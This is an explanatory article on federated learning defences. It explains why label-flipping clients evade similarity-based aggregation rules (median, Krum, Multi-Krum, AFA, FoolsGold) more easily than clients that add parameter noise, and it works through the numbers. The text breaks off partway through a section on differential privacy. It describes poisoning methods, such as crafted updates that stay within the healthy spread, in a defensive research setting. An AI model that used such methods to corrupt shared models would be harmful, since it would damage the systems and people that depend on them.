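# Why malicious clients are harder to detect than faulty clients from model-parameter similarity in federated learning

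## What does the server see, and what are faulty and malicious clients?

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data from many owners without requiring them to hand the data over. Each owner, or *client*, trains a copy of the model on its own machine and sends back the result, and a central *server* combines the results. Clients may be millions of phones or a handful of organisations. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the technique's name and its standard algorithm. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's phone keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice classifier among its uses.

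Hospitals are a common example of the small kind. Suppose ten of them want a model that predicts diabetes from routine measurements, but privacy law keeps them from pooling patient records. *Robust Aggregation for Adaptive Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Grama, Musat and colleagues, 2020) simulated this case with 614 training records, giving three clients 39 each, three 59 and four 80. If a hospital sends a bad model because its equipment is broken, its labels are wrong or someone there wants the project to fail, the server has to notice without access to patient records. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this by comparing the clients' models with one another. The claim at issue here is that such comparisons catch some bad clients much more easily than others.

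### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its *parameters*. In round $t$ of Federated Averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, the server sends the current global parameters $w_t$ to the clients it has selected. Each client $k$ then improves them on its own data by gradient descent. It takes a small batch $b$ of examples, measures the model's error on them with a loss function $\ell$, and moves the parameters a little way in the direction that lowers the error:

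$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w; b),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After a few passes over its data the client sends its new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$ to the server, which takes a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k.$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total over the participating clients. A hospital with 80 of the 614 diabetes records gets a weight of about 0.13, and one with 39 records gets about 0.06. The average becomes the next global model, and the cycle repeats. The diabetes simulation runs for 50 rounds.

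It is often easier to work with the *update* $\Delta^k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, the difference between the parameters client $k$ sent and those it started from. Since the weights $\frac{n_k}{n}$ add up to 1, the averaging formula is the same as $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\Delta^k$. The server knows $w_t$, so it can convert between parameters and updates.

At the end of a round, the server has the old global model, one list of parameters per client, and the clients' dataset sizes. It has no examples, no labels and no record of how the training went. McMahan and colleagues wanted the server to receive only what it needs to improve the model, so that an attacker who broke into it would find no raw data. This also means that nobody can check the data. Avent and colleagues give the example of a bug that inverts the pixels of every image on a client. Standard data analysis would often find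 such a bug in a data centre, but a federated server cannot detect it directly. Reading the parameters doesn't help much either. The smallest digit-recognition network in the FedAvg experiments had 199,210 parameters, and no single one shows that a label was wrong.

Some systems use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the clients' combined update. Any method that compares clients by their parameters needs the server to receive each client's parameters separately, which this protocol prevents.

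### Two ways to compare lists of numbers

Most comparisons use one of two measures. *Euclidean distance* is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to as many dimensions as the model has parameters:

$$\lVert a-b\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

*Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows from the origin:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

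Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and it ignores their lengths.

Suppose each model has only two parameters, and let $a = (3, 4)$. The list $b = (6, 8)$ points in the same direction as $a$ but is twice as long, so its cosine similarity to $a$ is 1 and its Euclidean distance from $a$ is 5. The list $c = (4, 3)$ is as long as $a$ but points in a slightly different direction, so its cosine similarity to $a$ is 0.96 and its Euclidean distance from $a$ is about 1.4. So $b$ is closer to $a$ by cosine similarity, but $c$ is much closer by Euclidean distance.

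Cosine similarity also depends on whether the server compares parameters or updates. Let the global model be $(10, 10)$, and let two clients return $(10.3, 10.4)$ and $(9.7, 9.6)$. Their updates, $(0.3, 0.4)$ and $(-0.3, -0.4)$, point in opposite directions and have a cosine similarity of −1. Their parameters have a cosine similarity of about 0.99995, because the global model they share is much larger than the changes. The Euclidean distance is 1 in both cases, because subtracting the same global model from both clients' parameters doesn't change the difference between them.

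### Clients that differ for innocent reasons

This comparison is informative only if honest clients should resemble one another, and how closely they do depends on their data. Data are *IID* (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, as if someone had shuffled all the records and dealt them out at random. Otherwise, they are *non-IID*. Avent and colleagues note that the IID assumption almost never holds in real federated learning, because clients collect their own data.

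They also classify the ways clients can differ, and hospitals provide examples of each. One hospital may have more patients than another. A specialist clinic may see far more diabetics than a general practice, so the proportions of the labels differ. Two hospitals may measure the same thing with different equipment, or the same disease may look different in different populations. Two hospitals may also give identical measurements different labels, for example because they use different diagnostic thresholds. In that last case, an honest client disagrees with the others about the right answer, which to the server looks much like a client with wrong labels.

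Experimenters mostly create non-IID clients artificially, by cutting up a standard dataset unevenly. MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, is a favourite. The usual tool is the *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over lists of positive shares that add up to 1. In its symmetrical form, for $K$ clients, the probability density of the shares $p_1, \dots, p_K$ is proportional to

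$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\,\alpha-1}.$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how uneven the shares tend to be. For each class, such as the digit 7, the experimenter draws one list of shares and gives client $k$ the fraction $p_k$ of that class's images. *Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks* (2019) describes this procedure with $\alpha = 0.5$. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019), Hsu, Qi and Brown instead drew a mix of classes for each client, which let them give all 100 clients exactly 500 images. In their version, all clients have the same mix as $\alpha$ grows without limit, and each client holds a single class as $\alpha$ shrinks to 0.

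MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so an even split among 30 clients would give each client 200 images per digit. The class-by-class procedure keeps this average, but the standard deviation is about 270 images at $\alpha = 0.5$ and about 540 at $\alpha = 0.1$, where roughly two in three clients hold fewer than 20 images of any given digit and a few clients hold most of that digit's images.

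Papers describe the same value of $\alpha$ differently. *FedRAD* (Sturluson, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) calls a split with $\alpha = 0.5$ "slightly non-IID" and reserves "very non-IID" for 0.1, while *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses 0.5 to study severe heterogeneity.

### The two kinds of bad client

*FedRAD* is also the source of the claim about detection. It proposes a defence that judges clients by their models' predictions on a set of unlabelled images, and as part of the motivation its authors distinguish two kinds of bad client. Write $\mathrm{Train}(w_t, D_k)$ for the parameters that result when client $k$ runs the normal training procedure from the global model $w_t$ on its dataset $D_k$. Then:

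- A *healthy* client has correct labels and sends $\mathrm{Train}(w_t, D_k)$ unaltered.
- A *faulty* client sends $\mathrm{Train}(w_t, D_k) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, drawn separately for every parameter. Sturluson and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a variance of 20.
- A *malicious* client sends $\mathrm{Train}(w_t, \tilde D_k)$, where $\tilde D_k$ contains the same inputs as $D_k$ with deliberately wrong labels. In the *FedRAD* experiments these clients set every label to 0 before training, so that they taught the model to call every digit a zero. Changing labels in this way is a *label-flipping attack*.

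Sturluson and colleagues claim that malicious clients are harder to detect from their model parameters than faulty ones, because malicious clients follow the same training procedure as healthy clients and their parameters are not extremely noisy. They argue that the parameters of malicious and healthy clients therefore have similar distributions, so the two are hard to separate using similarity measures when the data are non-IID.

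They base this on the error rates of several defences on MNIST, though how well those numbers support it is a separate question. A later paper, *AntiFLipper* (2025), presents a defence against label flipping and gives similar reasoning, noting that the attack can take place within ordinary local training and produce updates of ordinary size.

Grama and colleagues, a group at Imperial College London that overlaps with the *FedRAD* team, distinguished the two kinds of client a year before *FedRAD*. In their scheme, malicious clients change the labels before training starts, and "Byzantine or faulty" clients send noisy parameters in every round. They credited the scheme to Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu's *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (2019), which introduced the AFA defence.

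The AFA paper includes both kinds of client, but they match *FedRAD*'s only loosely. Its "byzantine" clients do no training and just add noise to the global model they received, $w_t$. The noise has a *standard deviation* of 20, so it is about four and a half times as large as noise with a variance of 20. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe these clients as "faulty or malicious", so they did not treat noise as a sign that a client was merely faulty. They also tested "noisy" clients, which have correct labels but corrupted input images and have no counterpart in *FedRAD*.

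### Other people's words

Papers outside this group use "Byzantine" differently. The term comes from the theory of distributed computing, where it covers any misbehaviour. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) refers to "completely arbitrary behaviors" of some machines, and *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) includes software bugs, hardware defects, hacked machines and maliciously labelled data in the term. In that sense, label-flipping and noisy clients are both Byzantine. *BRFID* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, for example, calls its label-flipping client Byzantine.

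The meanings of "faulty" and "malicious" can even be reversed from one paper to another. *ASMR* (Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) sorts clients by intent. Its malicious clients tamper on purpose, and the main examples are adding noise to an update and reversing its direction. Its "unreliable" clients train in good faith on bad data, such as microscope images of tissue with grease spots. *Beyond Parameter Space* (Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) goes further, listing incorrect labels among the causes of accidental, "faulty" updates and treating parameter noise as an attack. A reader who applied those definitions to the *FedRAD* claim would take it to mean nearly the opposite of its intended meaning.

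Security researchers' terms for attacks fit *FedRAD*'s distinction best. *Data poisoning* alters only the training data, while *model poisoning* alters the training procedure or the update itself. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) divides poisoning attacks this way, as did Avent and colleagues in 2019.

### Before training or after it

The claim is about where the corruption enters. A malicious client trains on wrong labels, which affect its parameters only through gradient descent, so the result is something normal training can produce from $w_t$. Noise enters a faulty client's parameters after training, and nothing smooths it before they reach the server.

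This does not depend on intent. If one of the ten hospitals has a broken export script that writes 0, for "no diabetes", in the diagnosis column of every record, it sends the server exactly the same numbers as a saboteur who set all the labels to 0 by hand, provided the records and training settings are the same. Likewise, a failing memory chip and an attacker with a random-number generator may corrupt the parameters identically. Even the *FedRAD* and healthcare papers are inconsistent on this point. Just before defining their two kinds of client, both mention wrongly annotated data as a real-world problem and call the clients that have it "faulty".

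Intent does affect what a client might do next, because an attacker can adapt and a broken script does not. Avent and colleagues warn that attackers who can see the model or the honest updates may be able to tailor what they send so that its size and spread look normal. Such an attacker also corrupts the update after training, or skips training altogether, but differs from *FedRAD*'s faulty client, which sends large, random noise and doesn't try to hide it.

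## How does a server judge clients by the similarity of their parameters?

Ordinary averaging gives a server no protection against a bad client. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* proves that if the server combines updates with any fixed non-zero weights, a single client can choose the result. Suppose five clients have equal weight, four of them send the number 1, and the fifth wants the average to be 100. It sends 496, since (4 + 496) / 5 = 100. The fifth client must know what the others sent to hit a target exactly, but it can do a lot of damage without that knowledge by sending a very large number.

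*Robust aggregation rules* replace the average with a calculation that a few unusual clients can't shift as much. The rules differ in whether they score individual clients and in what they compare each client with. Below, $K$ is the number of clients that send a model in a round, $w^k$ is the model from client $k$, and $f$ is the number of bad clients the server prepares for.

### The median of each parameter

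The simplest rule takes each parameter separately and uses the median of the clients' values:

$$w_j = \mathrm{median}(w_j^1, w_j^2, \dots, w_j^K) \quad \text{for every parameter } j.$$

The server can combine the clients' models by taking their *coordinate-wise median*, or COMED. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed this method in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* for clients that send gradients, but it works the same way on whole models. Adding the global model to every update adds the global model to the median too, so the server gets the same new model from parameters as from updates.

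If fewer than half the clients are bad, the median of each parameter stays between the lowest and highest healthy values, whatever the bad clients send. They can still shift it within that range. With 30 clients, the median is halfway between the 15th and 16th lowest values. If 10 bad clients all send values below everyone else's, those two are the 5th and 6th lowest of the 20 healthy values, so the median moves from the middle of the healthy group to about its lower quartile. The bad clients can do this to every parameter at once.

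Yin and colleagues worked out how much this costs. They assumed that every client holds $N$ examples drawn independently from one distribution, and that the gradients have limited variance and limited skewness (lopsidedness). If a share $q$ of the clients is bad and the loss function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, the error of the learned parameters is of order

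$$\frac{q}{\sqrt N} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{NK}} + \frac1N,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of parameters. No method can do better than the first two terms. The quantity $1/\sqrt N$ measures how much healthy clients differ from one another by chance, so the harm that bad clients can do grows with their share and with the natural spread of the healthy ones. Yin and colleagues also noted that bad clients can cause significant damage with moderate values, which are hard to detect.

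COMED does not label clients as bad, score them, or exclude any of them, and it gives a client with 39 records the same weight as one with 80.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

*Krum* does score clients. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* introduced it, and Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, published the work at a conference later that year. The server measures the Euclidean distance between every pair of models. For each client it takes the $K-f-2$ other models closest to that client's model and adds up the squared distances:

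$$s(k) = \sum_{l \,\in\, \text{nearest } K-f-2} \lVert w^k - w^l\rVert^2.$$

The server uses the model of the client with the lowest score as the next global model. As with the median, it can use either parameters or updates.

Two bad clients working together can defeat a rule that picks the model with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose seven clients each send a single number. Five healthy clients send 0, one bad client sends 60, and its accomplice sends 10, the average of all seven numbers. Each healthy client's squared distances add up to 60² + 10² = 3,700. The accomplice's add up to 5 × 10² + 50² = 3,000, so the rule picks the accomplice. Krum with $f = 2$ avoids this by using only the three nearest models, which gives each healthy client a score of 0 and the accomplice a score of 300.

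The server could also check every group of $K-f$ clients and choose the one whose models are closest together. This also resists models that are far from the rest, but with 30 clients and 10 bad ones the server would have to check about 30 million groups. Krum needs only the distances between pairs, so its computation grows with $K^2$ times the number of parameters.

Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < K$, so slightly fewer than half the clients may be bad. This condition ensures that at least one of the winner's $K-f-2$ neighbours is healthy, because at most $f$ of them can be bad. A bad client can win only if its score is no higher than any healthy client's, so it must stay close to healthy models.

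The proof also assumes that healthy clients' gradient estimates are IID and accurate. The true gradient must be longer than the typical error of a healthy estimate by a factor of at least

$$\eta = \sqrt{2\left(K-f+\frac{f(K-f-2)+f^2(K-f-1)}{K-2f-2}\right)}.$$

With five clients, one of them bad, $\eta$ is about 4.2. With 30 clients, 10 of them bad, as in the *FedRAD* experiments, it is about 24. Gradients shrink as training approaches a solution, so this condition eventually fails, and the proof shows only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small.

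Choosing one client wastes the work of all the others, so *Multi-Krum* averages the $m$ best-scoring models instead. The 2017 paper picked them one at a time, removing each chosen model and running Krum again on the rest. It also suggested scoring all the models once and taking the $m$ with the lowest scores, but left open whether that was safe. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define Multi-Krum the second way and prove a bound for it. Their version counts one more neighbour per client than the original rule.

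One measure of a rule's robustness is the squared distance between its output and the healthy clients' average, divided by the healthy clients' variance, in the worst case. With 30 clients, 10 of them bad, no rule can guarantee a value below 1. The proven upper bound is about 11.7 for Krum and about 9.7 for Multi-Krum when it averages the best 20 clients. These values are multiples of the variance, so a rule's output can drift further from the healthy average when healthy clients differ more.

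Both rules need the server to choose $f$, which it usually doesn't know. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses Krum when the estimate of $f$ may differ from the true number. Multi-Krum with $m = K-f$ discards healthy models if the estimate is too high, and must include some bad models if it is too low.

### Five clients by hand

Suppose there are five clients whose models have two parameters each. Clients A, B, C and D are healthy, and the server sets $f = 1$, so each client's score is the sum of the squared distances from its model to the 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 nearest models. In the first run, E is a faulty client that sends (1000, −500), which is far from the other models. In the second, E is a malicious client that sends (12, 10), which is similar to them.

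| Client | Model | Score when E sends (1000, −500) | Score when E sends (12, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 12) | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| B | (11, 11) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| C | (12, 12) | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| D | (11, 14) | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| E | see column headings | about 2.5 million | 2 + 4 = 6 |

In the first run, the plain average is (208.8, −90.2), which is useless. Krum chooses B's model, (11, 11). The first parameters in order are 10, 11, 11, 12 and 1000, and the second are −500, 11, 12, 12 and 14, so the median is (11, 12), a model that no client sent. Multi-Krum with $m = 4$ drops E and returns (11, 12.25), the average of the four healthy models.

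In the second run, Krum still chooses B and the median is still (11, 12). Multi-Krum must drop one client, and D, a healthy client whose model is a little unusual, now has the highest score. It drops D, keeps the bad client E and returns (11.25, 11.25), about 1.03 from the healthy average. The plain average, which uses no defence, is (11.2, 11.8), only about 0.49 away.

### Adaptive Federated Averaging

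*Adaptive Federated Averaging* (AFA) is the rule that Muñoz-González and colleagues proposed in 2019. The server doesn't have to say in advance how many clients are bad. It compares each client with the aggregate instead of with every other client, removes the ones that stand out, and repeats. The steps in each round are:

1. Treat all the clients as good, and set a threshold $\xi = 2$.
2. Average the good clients' models, weighting client $k$ by $p_k n_k$, where $n_k$ is its number of training examples and $p_k$ is its reputation (explained below).
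3. Compute the cosine similarity $s_k$ between each good client's parameters and this average.
4. Find the mean, the median and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of these similarities.
5. If the mean is below the median, remove every client with $s_k < \text{median} - \xi\sigma$. Otherwise, remove every client with $s_k > \text{median} + \xi\sigma$.
6. If anyone was removed, raise $\xi$ by 0.5 and return to step 2. If not, the average of the remaining clients becomes the global model.

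Step 5 uses the fact that outliers pull a mean further than they pull a median. If a few clients have unusually low similarities, the mean falls below the median, and the server looks for bad clients on the low side. It is less obvious why a client should ever be too similar to the average. But a client that sends enormous numbers drags the average towards itself, so its own similarity is close to 1 while the healthy clients' similarities drop. (The paper's prose has the second inequality the wrong way round, which would throw out nearly everyone. Its algorithm has the version given here.)

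In the first run of the five clients, the equally weighted average is (208.8, −90.2). The cosine similarities are 0.28 for A, 0.37 for B and C, 0.26 for D and 0.998 for E. Their mean is 0.45 and their median is 0.37, so the server looks for outliers on the high side. The standard deviation is 0.276, which puts the cutoff at 0.37 + 2 × 0.276 = 0.92, and the server removes E. On the second pass, the four healthy clients all have similarities above 0.997, none crosses the new cutoff, and the result is (11, 12.25).

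When E sends (12, 10) instead, its similarity is 0.9932, the lowest of the five but above the cutoff of 0.9929. AFA therefore keeps all five clients and returns the plain average.

With the starting value $\xi = 2$, the first pass catches all the bad clients if they are a minority, all the healthy clients have one similarity, and all the bad clients have another. If the gap between the two similarities is $d$ and a share $q$ of the clients are bad, the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. This is less than $d/2$ when $q$ is below one half, so the gap is more than two standard deviations. After $\xi$ increases to 2.5, a pass catches only groups smaller than a fifth of the remaining clients, by the same calculation.

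Real healthy clients differ in similarity, and this spread makes the test much less sensitive. If 30% of the clients are bad and share one low similarity, while the healthy similarities follow a normal distribution, the gap between the two groups has to be about nine times the healthy clients' standard deviation before the first pass removes the bad ones. The bad clients raise $\sigma$ and pull the median towards their own similarity.

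### Reputation and blocking

AFA also remembers how each client behaved in earlier rounds. It describes a client's reliability with a *Beta distribution*, a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. Every client starts with Beta(3, 3), which is centred on 0.5. Each round in which the client survives the test adds 1 to the first number, and each round in which the test removes it adds 1 to the second. The reputation $p_k$ is the mean of the distribution:

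$$p_k = \frac{3 + \text{good rounds}}{6 + \text{good rounds} + \text{bad rounds}}.$$

A client with five good rounds has a reputation of 8/11, or about 0.73, and one with five bad rounds has 3/11, or about 0.27. If both passed the test in the next round with datasets of equal size, the first would have almost three times the weight of the second.

The server permanently blocks a client when the probability that its reliability is 0.5 or less exceeds a limit $\delta$. Muñoz-González and colleagues mostly give $\delta = 0.95$ and say that blocking takes at least five rounds. One sentence of the paper gives 0.5 instead, which would block a client after a single bad round. By the formula, the probability is 0.945 after five bad rounds in a row, just under the limit of 0.95, and 0.967 after six.

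The server takes longer to block a client with a good record. After ten good rounds, a client is blocked only after 20 consecutive bad ones, although the test still discards its model in each of those bad rounds. The reputation is also only as accurate as the test, since a bad client that passes every round builds up a good record.

Blocking clients saves communication, and the server saves computation by comparing each client with one average. With 100 clients training on MNIST, Muñoz-González and colleagues measured aggregation times per round of 0.35 seconds for AFA, 4.51 for Multi-Krum, 3.68 for COMED and 0.03 for plain averaging.

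### FoolsGold distrusts clients that are too alike

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, used similarity the opposite way, to counter *sybils*, fake clients that one attacker creates to gain influence. Sybils all push the model towards the same goal, so their updates should resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do, at least when honest clients hold different data. The paper's defence, *FoolsGold*, reduces the weight of clients that resemble another client too closely.

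The server adds up each client's updates over all the rounds so far and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. For a neural network, it compares only the output layer, and it can narrow this to the parameters that matter most for predictions. Adding up the rounds helps because two sybils that train on different small batches may send quite different updates in any one round, while their totals point the same way.

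Each client's weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client. Before computing it, the server scales down an honest-looking client's similarity to a more suspicious one, so that an honest client doesn't suffer for happening to resemble a sybil. It then divides all the weights by the largest one, so that at least one client keeps its full influence, and applies

$$a_k \leftarrow \ln\frac{a_k}{1-a_k} + 0.5,$$

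cutting off the result at 0 and 1. This turns every weight below about 0.38 into 0 and every weight above about 0.62 into 1. Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and an honest client has a similarity of 0.1 to both. The sybils start with weights of 0.05 and end with 0, and the honest client ends with 1.

Krum would treat the same behaviour as a good sign, because it gives low, favourable scores to clients with close neighbours. FoolsGold doesn't need an honest majority. When Fung and colleagues tested it with 990 sybils against 10 honest clients, it prevented the attack. However, FoolsGold needs an honest client for every class of data, and it is weakest against a lone attacker, because no other client is sending similar updates. Fung and colleagues therefore recommended combining it with a defence such as Multi-Krum.

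### The assumption behind COMED, Krum and AFA

COMED, Krum, Multi-Krum and AFA all assume that most clients are healthy and that healthy clients resemble one another more than they resemble bad clients.

A server that has only the models cannot avoid the majority condition. If half the clients send one model and half send another, the server cannot tell which half is healthy. Bareilles and colleagues state the general result that no rule can bound the distance between its output and the healthy average unless more than half the clients are healthy. Krum needs slightly more than a bare majority because of the extra 2 in its condition.

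The resemblance condition is the limited variance of healthy gradients for the median, the factor $\eta$ for Krum, and the gap measured in standard deviations for AFA. All three rules compare a bad client's distance with the natural spread among healthy clients, and uneven data widens that spread. Because they check whether a model is typical rather than whether it is good, a malicious client that stays within the healthy spread can pass and an honest client with unusual data can fail.

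The *FedRAD* claim also applies here. Large random noise breaks the resemblance condition in the way these rules are designed to detect, but training on wrong labels may not. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes the median, the trimmed mean (which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging) and Krum for relying on malicious updates being statistical outliers.

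### Which rules are still in use

Krum and Multi-Krum remain standard aggregation methods. Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, has both built in. Its *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum* defines Krum as a special case of Multi-Krum. Bareilles and colleagues cite 11 papers, three from 2025, as signs that practitioners prefer Multi-Krum to Krum. The survey by P V and colleagues lists both among current robust aggregation methods, along with the median and the trimmed mean, and describes comparing each update with an aggregate or trusted model as a common way to detect malicious updates.

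Researchers are also still developing AFA's idea of a reputation that builds up over time. Younesi and colleagues' FLARE scores each client on its performance, how statistically unusual it is and its behaviour over time, then classes it as trusted, suspicious or untrusted. Suspicious clients keep part of their weight, and a client that improves can regain its standing, whereas AFA never selects a blocked client again.

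## Why does parameter noise usually stand out?

Random parameter noise nearly always puts a model far outside the spread of healthy models, because small errors in hundreds of thousands of parameters add up to a large distance.

### The length of a noise vector

Suppose a faulty client adds noise $\varepsilon = (\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_d)$ to its $d$ parameters, where each $\varepsilon_i$ is an independent Gaussian draw with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. On average $\varepsilon_i^2$ equals $\sigma^2$, so the squared length, which is the sum of $d$ such terms, averages $\sigma^2 d$. The length is therefore about

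$$\lVert\varepsilon\rVert \approx \sigma\sqrt d.$$

This length hardly varies from one draw to the next. Each $\varepsilon_i^2$ has variance $2\sigma^4$, so the squared length has standard deviation $\sigma^2\sqrt{2d}$. The length itself therefore has a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt2$, however many parameters there are.

The network that Muñoz-González and colleagues trained on MNIST has layers of 784, 512, 256 and 10 units. Counting weights and biases, it has

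$$(784\cdot512+512)+(512\cdot256+256)+(256\cdot10+10) = 535{,}818$$

parameters, and the square root of that is about 732. Sturluson and colleagues also trained a three-layer fully connected network on MNIST, so this one is a reasonable stand-in for theirs. Their noise had a variance of 20, or a standard deviation of about 4.47, which gives a length of about 4.47 × 732 ≈ 3,270, give or take 3.

A healthy model is far shorter. PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, starts a network of this shape at a length of about 16 by default, so we can assume a length of 20 after training. The healthy model's dot product with a noisy version of itself is 20² = 400 plus a random term with a standard deviation of about 89. Dividing by the two lengths gives a cosine similarity of about 400 / (20 × 3,270) ≈ 0.006, so the two models are almost at right angles.

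Two independent noise vectors are also nearly at right angles to each other, with a cosine similarity of typically $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.001. Two noisy clients are therefore about $\sqrt2$ × 3,270 ≈ 4,630 apart, further than either is from a healthy client, so they can't form a cluster that Krum would select instead of the healthy group. Suppose healthy models are 2 apart and 10 of 30 clients are noisy. With $f = 10$, Krum adds up 18 squared distances per client, totalling 72 for a healthy client and about 190 million for a noisy one.

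The coordinate-wise median resists noise for a different reason. For any one parameter, a noisy client's value is about equally likely to land above or below the healthy values, so most of the noisy clients cancel one another out. Ten noisy clients typically move the median by one or two places in the ranking of the 20 healthy values, while ten clients whose values all fall on the same side can move it by five. Noise also partly cancels in a plain average, but the average of the 30 models still contains noise of length $3{,}270 \times \sqrt{10}/30 \approx 345$, about 17 times the length of a healthy model.

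### Noise too faint to notice

The noise vector is as long as the distance between two healthy models when $\sigma\sqrt d = 2$, which gives $\sigma \approx 0.003$. Sturluson and colleagues used a $\sigma$ about 1,600 times as large. The table shows the effect of noise levels between these two values for the network above, still assuming that healthy models have length 20 and are 2 apart.

| Standard deviation of the noise per parameter | Length of the noise | Distance from a healthy model | Cosine similarity to a healthy model |
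|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (healthy client) | 0 | 2 | 0.995 |
| 0.001 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.994 |
| 0.003 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.989 |
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 73 | 73 | 0.26 |
| 4.47 (*FedRAD*) | 3,270 | 3,270 | 0.006 |
| 20 (AFA paper) | 14,640 | 14,640 | 0.001 |

At a noise level of 0.003, a noisy client is about 3 from the healthy models. Whether a server detects it depends on how much the distances between healthy models vary. If some healthy pairs are 1.5 apart and others 3, the noisy client will probably go undetected. The noise level at which a client starts to stand out also falls as networks grow. With 100 million parameters and healthy models still 2 apart, it is 0.0002.

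Missing noise this faint does little harm. Independent noise has to be large to do much damage, and large noise is easy to see. If 10 of 30 clients add independent noise of length 2, the average moves by only $2\times\sqrt{10}/30 \approx 0.2$. If those 10 clients instead all moved their models by 2 in the same direction, the average would move by 0.67. With 1,000 bad clients among 3,000, the noise would move the average by about 0.02, while the shared direction would still move it by 0.67.

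This reasoning applies only to noise that enters after training. In the AFA paper, some clients trained on images with uniform noise of up to ±1.4 added to every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on such images produces an ordinary, slightly worse update. On the CIFAR-10 dataset, AFA blocked only 20% of these clients when there were 10 clients in total, and 2.7% when there were 100. Their presence did not change the model's error, which was about 32% with 10 clients and 36% with 100.

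### When the average itself is noisy

AFA compares each client with an average that may already contain the noise. The numbers below are a worked example of this case and do not come from either paper.

Suppose 10 of 30 equally weighted clients send noisy models. The average then contains noise of length 345, made up of one noise vector from each noisy client. A noisy client's cosine similarity to the average is therefore about $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, while a healthy client's is only about 20/345 ≈ 0.06. A server that removed the least similar clients would remove the healthy ones.

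AFA's check of the mean against the median allows for this. Here the mean is 0.14 and the median is 0.06, so it looks for outliers on the high side. If a share $q$ of the clients is noisy, the gap between the two groups is $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ standard deviations, so AFA removes the noisy group only if

$$\xi\sqrt{q(1-q)} < 1.$$

With $q = 1/3$, the left side is 0.94 on AFA's first pass ($\xi = 2$) and 1.18 on its second ($\xi = 2.5$). AFA succeeds narrowly on the first pass, with a cutoff of 0.30 against similarities of 0.32, and would fail on the second. With 30% noisy clients, as in the AFA paper, the left side is 0.92. Muñoz-González and colleagues split the data equally among their clients, and AFA blocked every noisy one.

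Unequal datasets can eliminate the narrow margin, because a noisy client's similarity to the average grows with its weight. Suppose four of the ten noisy clients have 30% more data than the average client and six have 20% less. The four larger clients have a similarity of about 0.40, above the cutoff of 0.31, so the first pass removes them. The six smaller ones have a similarity of about 0.25 and remain. In the second pass, 6 of the remaining 26 clients are noisy, so the left side of the condition is 2.5 × 0.42 = 1.05, and AFA stops. The global model then contains noise of length about 260, or 13 times the length of a healthy model, and the reputations of the six noisy clients rise. Sturluson and colleagues' IID split had slight differences in dataset size, which may partly explain why AFA did badly against ten noisy clients in their experiments.

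A server can avoid the problem by comparing clients with a reference that the noise barely affects, such as the coordinate-wise median. Healthy clients would then have similarities above 0.99 and noisy ones about 0.006. Krum also avoids the average by measuring distances between pairs of clients.

### Honest clients that add noise on purpose

A healthy client may also add noise to protect its training data, because trained models can leak information about that data. The standard protection is *differential privacy*, which guarantees that changing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor $e^B$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. Here $B$ is the *privacy budget* (papers usually write it as ε), and a smaller budget means more privacy. A client usually limits the length of its gradients and then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. Like a faulty client,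 it therefore sends the result of honest training plus noise.

Grama and colleagues warned that such noise could weaken distance-based defences, and tested this on two sets of medical records. Each client released 10% of its trained parameters after adding Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. They compared plain averaging, Multi-Krum, COMED and AFA, first with only healthy clients and then with bad clients included.

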